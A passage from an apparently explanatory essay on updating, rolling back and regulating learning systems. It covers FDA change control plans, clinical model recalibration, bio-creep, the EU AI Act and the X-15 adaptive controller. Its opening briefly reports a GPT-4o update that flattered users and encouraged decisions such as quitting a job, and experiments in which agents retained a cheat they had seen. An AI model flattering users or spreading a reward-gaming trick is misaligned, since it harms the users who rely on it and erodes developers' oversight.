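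A model's effects on people are harder to reverse than the update itself. Someone who quit a job with GPT-4o's encouragement has still quit, and a programmer who stopped checking an agent's edits may not start again just because the agent has changed. The developer can use its logs to find the people who were exposed and tell them what was wrong and when, so that they can review decisions made in that period, though some can't be reversed. OpenAI hadn't announced its update in advance, so users were less likely to work out why ChatGPT had changed. Ratings collected soon after a rollback may mislead, since users who enjoyed the flattery may rate the restored version lower.

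Training on logs from the bad version can pass its faults to later versions. If it was live for three days, it will supply about a tenth of a monthly training batch. Developers can avoid this by recording which version produced each example, keeping the affected examples out of training, and using some of them as test cases. This is easier offline, because the data are held in a batch before training. In a cycle like Composer's, each checkpoint is trained on users' reactions to the previous one. If a fault goes unnoticed for three releases, the developer has to return to the checkpoint before the fault and discard all later training.

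A complete rollback has to restore smaller records along with the weights. When Qin and colleagues restored an old version of a robot skill, their software didn't rebuild the skill's internal history of its best rewards. The history could still refer to a version no longer in use, so the next comparison might use the wrong standard.

Copies in other agents' memories also survive a rollback. The developer can restore an earlier snapshot of a shared memory or, if each entry is labeled with its origin, remove only the entries that came from the bad version. Labels don't help once another agent has put the lesson into its own words. The best available remedy is then to start the affected agents with an empty context. In Vaid's experiments, this removed most of the lasting effect of seeing a cheat, but it also removes whatever else the agents were keeping track of.

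Finally, Qin and colleagues point out that rollback restores a skill's parameters, but how well they work depends on conditions that may have changed since the old version was trained. An old coding agent may call a tool that no longer exists, and a loan scorer from two years ago may be less accurate than the faulty one it replaces. Lonkar therefore treats rollback as a procedure to test in advance, with a record of the tools, memory format and routing settings that the old version needs. The developer can also run the fallback on a sample of current cases, without acting on its outputs, and retrain it on trusted data when its performance starts to drop. If the fallback is already too outdated to use, a lender can send applications to human underwriters until a new candidate passes.

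## Rules for medical devices and aircraft that keep learning

Even quickly restoring the previous version of a stroke detector doesn't help patients whose blocked arteries the new version missed, so regulators of medical devices and aircraft try to decide which changes to allow before any update reaches users. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) long approved only "locked" algorithms, which stay as they were at approval, and makers had to submit each significant change for a new review. When the FDA issued new guidance in December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that the AI devices on the US market were still locked.

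### Approving a change before it exists

Since December 2022, US law has let makers get future changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which FDA reviews together with the device. A later change needs no new submission if the plan includes it and the maker carries it out as the plan describes. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for an AI device should contain. FDA issued a new version in August 2025, and the summary by Jha, in *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*, lists the same three parts:

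- The description of modifications names each planned change. It says whether software or people will carry it out, whether it will apply to every device or only at certain hospitals, and how often updates will happen.
- The modification protocol sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests and the pass marks for each change, and how users will learn about it.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

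The FDA recommends including only a few specific changes, and the device has to keep its intended use. The 2024 guidance illustrates these limits with hypothetical devices.

| Device | No new submission needed | New submission needed |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable | Retraining that reduces false alarms and keeps sensitivity within a set margin of the original's | A claim that the retrained model can predict instability before it starts |
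| Software that analyzes photographs of skin lesions | Use on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's specifications | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients instead of doctors |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for a particular group of patients, tested as planned | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |

The ventilator example shows that the FDA approves the testing method as well as the change. In it, the maker retrains the model for the intended group but lacks the agreed evidence that the new version is safe.

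FDA's testing requirements are strict. Makers should keep test data separate from training data and compare each new version with both the original and the latest one. If a version misses its pass mark, the maker records the failure and doesn't release it. The maker may repeat the test only if the cause of the failure is unrelated to the plan, which makes it harder to keep testing until a useless version passes by luck. FDA is less demanding about rollback, which it raises only as a question for makers to consider.

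The guidance isn't binding, but a maker who departs from an authorized plan can face seizure of the product or a court injunction. Changing the plan generally requires a new submission. Makers therefore have to guess, sometimes years ahead, which changes they will want.

US law also limits how changes under a plan can affect other products. Many makers get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device has a change control plan, the comparison must use the version FDA cleared, without the later changes, unless FDA has cleared the changed version in a later submission. A device that has become worse under its plan therefore can't lower the standard for its competitors.

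### Updates that nobody approves one by one

Both versions of the guidance cover devices that update automatically, and the 2024 text allows updates to range from less than once a year to continuous, so online adaptation is possible in principle. But FDA promises only to "consider" such plans, weighing the device's risks and its experience with such plans, and it suggests that makers set "boundaries or guardrails" on what automatic updates can do. In the monitor and ventilator examples, the maker retrains and tests the model before releasing it, which is offline recalibration.

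Automated insulin delivery, which people don't usually think of as AI, shows what such boundaries can look like. The Omnipod 5, which FDA cleared in 2022, is a wearable insulin pump that its user replaces about every three days. At each replacement, the system recalculates the user's baseline insulin rate from recent daily totals. Between replacements, it adjusts delivery every five minutes using glucose sensor readings. The formulas and the limits on delivery stay fixed. A bad estimate can still give someone too much or too little insulin, but only within a range the maker could test beforehand. The sensor also provides quick feedback that doesn't depend on whether the user is pleased, which most of the systems discussed so far lack.

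### Recalibrating a clinical model after every patient

*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, a review of the field, reports that hospitals update their prediction models much more often after monitoring has found a problem than without such a trigger.

*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes an example of triggered recalibration. Its models estimated whether patients in hospital with COVID-19 would survive for 28 days. After every 500 new patients, the system checked the latest 2,000 and recalibrated if predicted and observed risks differed by more than three percentage points on average. Updating reduced the average error in the predicted risks by about ten points. The researchers chose a method that adjusted both the overall level of predicted risk and how strongly the risk depended on the model's score. Changing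 a single number to move everyone's predicted risk up or down together worked almost as well.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models*, update after every outcome and set a limit on the harm this can do. Two of them worked at FDA. In the simplest version, the original model stays locked and a small formula corrects its score z:

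p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ₀ − θ₁z)).

Here p is the corrected probability, and only θ₀ and θ₁ change. The method starts with a probability distribution over θ₀ and θ₁ and updates it by Bayes' rule after each patient. A second method also allows for the right values to shift over time.

Two kinds of regret measure how well an updating method performs. Type I regret is how much worse the updated predictions are, on average, than those of the locked model. Type II regret is how much worse they are than predictions made with the best series of corrections chosen in hindsight. A locked model has no Type I regret, but its Type II regret can be large if the world changes.

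A simplified case shows how to limit Type I regret without assumptions about the data. Suppose each prediction is a weighted average of the probabilities from the original model and a revised model. Each model starts with a weight of one half, and Bayes' rule updates the weights after every outcome. The loss on each patient is −ln(q), where q is the predicted probability of the outcome that occurred. The combined method assigns any sequence of outcomes at least half the probability that the original model assigns it. Its total loss can therefore exceed the original's by at most ln 2, or about 0.69, however many patients there are and however bad the revision is. Over 1,000 patients, the excess loss averages less than 0.001 per patient.

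The full method considers a continuous range of corrections, and its limit gets looser as the number of adjustable parameters grows. Feng and colleagues kept Type I regret below 5% of the locked model's initial loss for simple recalibration, but allowed 10% when the correction also used ten patient variables. This link between parameter count and the limit is a more precise argument for small updates than the general argument that they are easier to inspect.

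In simulations with 500 patients, recalibration reduced an index of calibration error from 0.828 to 0.265 with the simpler method and to 0.241 with the other. Feng and colleagues also replayed 108,002 hospital admissions from 2012 to 2020, of which 2,756 led to a diagnosis of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The most extensive version, which combined the original model with one retrained every 270 admissions, raised the average AUC from 0.904 to 0.924 or 0.925, depending on the method.

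That improvement is weak evidence for the value of updating continuously. Feng and colleagues trained the locked model on only 2,500 admissions, 92 of them positive, so a model with years of extra data should beat it even if medicine hadn't changed. They didn't compare their method with, say, a yearly offline retrain. The evidence that updating can be made safe is stronger, but like the guarantee for adaptive prediction sets, it concerns an average. A 5% limit would allow the loss to double in one month out of 20 if it matched the locked model's in the other 19.

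The method also assumes that the outcome for one patient arrives before the next prediction. Feng, Emerson and Simon describe a blood test for cancer whose maker, GRAIL, judges it by whether a doctor diagnoses cancer within 30 months. This feedback is even slower than the loan scorer's. The test result is also likely to change what patients and doctors do, so the outcome it was supposed to predict may never be observable.

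### How acceptable updates add up to a worse device

Simulations of bio-creep by Feng, Emerson and Simon show how this can happen even if each update improves something. The tolerance was five percentage points for both sensitivity and specificity. Each candidate was 2.5 points worse than the current version on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated with each update. Every candidate therefore met the definition of an acceptable update. But after two updates, both measures were 1.25 points lower, and after 16 they would be ten points lower.

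The outcome depended on which earlier versions a candidate had to match:

| The candidate has to be acceptable compared with | Result in the simulations |
|---|---|
| The latest approved version | Both measures ended well below the original's when candidates slowly got worse |
| The original version | When candidates improved and then alternated between getting worse and better, the rule worked about as badly as approving everything |
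| Every version approved so far, with a limit on bad approvals | Bio-creep stayed under control |

The FDA recommends comparing an update with both the original and the latest version, which combines the first two rows. A much-improved device could therefore still lose its gains gradually, like the robot skill in Ma and Wu's example.

One of the stricter rules keeps the expected number of bad approvals at or below 0.2 in any window of 15 periods. Each test uses part of this allowance, and that part is restored once the test falls outside the window. If the allowance had to last forever, later tests would have almost none left, so even good updates would rarely pass and the device would gradually become locked again.

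Strict rules reduced performance only a little when candidates came from retraining on a growing dataset, because a later candidate usually included any small improvement that the rule had missed. They reduced it more when every candidate was four points better than the approved version. In that case, one of the strict rules ended about four points, or roughly one release, behind the rule that compared candidates only with the latest version.

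All these guarantees assume a stable population. In simulations where the ranking of versions changed over time, the strict rules performed poorly because bad updates looked better at particular moments. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) identifies the same limitation in earlier controls on bio-creep. This limitation is serious because drift is a main reason to update a device. Feng, Emerson and Simon suggest that experts could analyze the device thoroughly every couple of years, while an automatic rule approves updates in between. This would keep approval fast and give people a regular chance to notice when the rule's assumptions no longer hold.

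### The European Union's version

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 takes a similar approach for the systems it classes as high-risk, which include many medical devices and software that assesses people's creditworthiness. Before they go on the market, these systems must pass a conformity assessment, which checks them against the Act's requirements. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines as a change that the provider didn't plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented for the first assessment don't count as substantial.

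Article 15 also requires providers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that a system's biased outputs influence its future inputs, and to take measures against such feedback loops. The loan scorer has this kind of loop if its predictions raise interest rates and the higher rates cause defaults, but the Act doesn't specify how to measure the effect.

The Act is weaker than the American system in that the provider of a credit-scoring system carries out the conformity assessment itself, so the same company can choose the permitted range of changes and approve it. An AI medical device usually has to go through an outside body.

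Under the Act as adopted, these duties would begin in August 2026 for credit scoring and August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

### The aircraft that tuned itself

Aviation's experience with self-adjusting systems is much older. In the 1960s, NASA and the US Air Force flew the X-15, a rocket plane, to the edge of space. Its control surfaces had a strong effect in thick air and almost none in thin air, so the right gain, which is how far the controller moves a surface to correct a given error, changed enormously within minutes. The third aircraft, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96, which raised the gain until the control system began to oscillate slightly, then lowered it. This kept the gain close to the highest stable value.

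On November 15, 1967, an electrical disturbance interfered with the controls during the climb, and the aircraft later drifted off its heading and went into a spin at about 230,000 feet. The pilot, Michael Adams, recovered at roughly 120,000 feet, but the aircraft then began to pitch up and down. The controller did not lower the gain enough as the air thickened, and the swings grew until the aircraft broke apart, killing Adams.

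The accident investigators attributed the loss of heading to distraction, a misread instrument and possibly vertigo, so the adaptive controller didn't start the emergency, but it probably made it unsurvivable. In 2010, the control engineers Zachary Dydek, Anuradha Annaswamy and Eugene Lavretsky simulated the aircraft with a controller like the MH-96 and with a modern adaptive one. The modern design is based on a proof of stability and accounts for the limits of the actuators that move the control surfaces. It kept the simulated aircraft stable in conditions where the older design lost control. The crash is therefore evidence only against adapting without a tested limit.

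The X-15-3 had also survived 64 earlier flights. Even if those flights had all been alike, that record would be consistent with a failure rate of almost 5% per flight. None of them combined a spin, damaged controls and a steep dive into thick air. A learning system can work well for years because the conditions that make its learning rule fail haven't yet occurred.

#### Settings computed in advance

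The usual alternative is gain scheduling. Engineers choose many combinations of speed and altitude, compute a table of gains for them, and test the gains before the aircraft enters service. In flight, the controller measures the aircraft's speed and altitude and looks up or interpolates the gains. Its behavior changes during the flight, but the table stays the same, so one flight doesn't affect how the controller behaves on the next.

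Gain scheduling needs a measurement of current conditions but no feedback on whether the last action was good, so it could be useful where feedback is slow. For example, a lender could prepare and test scorecards for several levels of unemployment, then switch between them as official figures come out, without waiting a year for defaults. But a schedule covers only the conditions its designers thought of. A gain schedule for an intact aircraft may be wrong for one with a damaged wing, and a scorecard for high unemployment may be wrong for a recession unlike earlier ones.

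#### What aviation regulators accept

The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety separates "learned" systems, whose training ends before they enter service, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in use. It treats them as different problems for safety assurance and favors introducing AI step by step, starting with lower-risk uses. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance for machine learning, also from 2024, covers models trained offline and frozen before approval, and excludes learning during operation. An airline can still collect flight data, and a manufacturer can train a new model on it, but the new model must be approved as a change to the aircraft.

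In both medicine and aviation, someone approves the permitted range of change before the system uses it. An aircraft's gain schedule contains every setting the controller can choose, so engineers can test the settings directly. A medical device's change control plan may describe only a procedure for producing and testing models that don't exist yet. This gives makers more freedom, but safety then depends on whether the plan's tests are still the right ones when the maker uses them.

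### What waiting costs

Slow approval also harms people, though these harms are harder to see than those caused by a bad update. Suppose hospitals use a stroke detector on 1,000 patients with blocked arteries each month, and an update would raise its sensitivity from 87% to 91%. Each month of delay would lead to 40 more missed blockages, or 200 over a five-month review. A similar delay during the pandemic would have left doctors using the COVID-19 model while its predicted risks were off by at least ten percentage points on average.

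The balance depends on how common harmful updates are and how long they go unnoticed. Suppose a harmful update would lower sensitivity by the same four points, and that the review catches every one. If a share p of candidates is harmful and a harmful one would otherwise stay in use for m months, a five-month review prevents more missed blockages than it causes when

p × m > 5(1 − p).

If one candidate in five is harmful, the wait for a new review is justified only if a harmful version would otherwise go unnoticed for more than 20 months. If half are harmful, the threshold falls to five months. A change control plan improves this trade-off for the changes it covers, because the maker must still test each version but doesn't have to wait for a new review.

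In aviation, much of the burden of these rules falls on operators. Airlines have to keep using an older model while a better one awaits approval, and pilots of damaged aircraft may lack a controller that could adapt to the damage. It is hard to estimate how many accidents such controllers would prevent, since few have flown outside research programs. Only wider use could provide the evidence that regulators would probably require before approving it.
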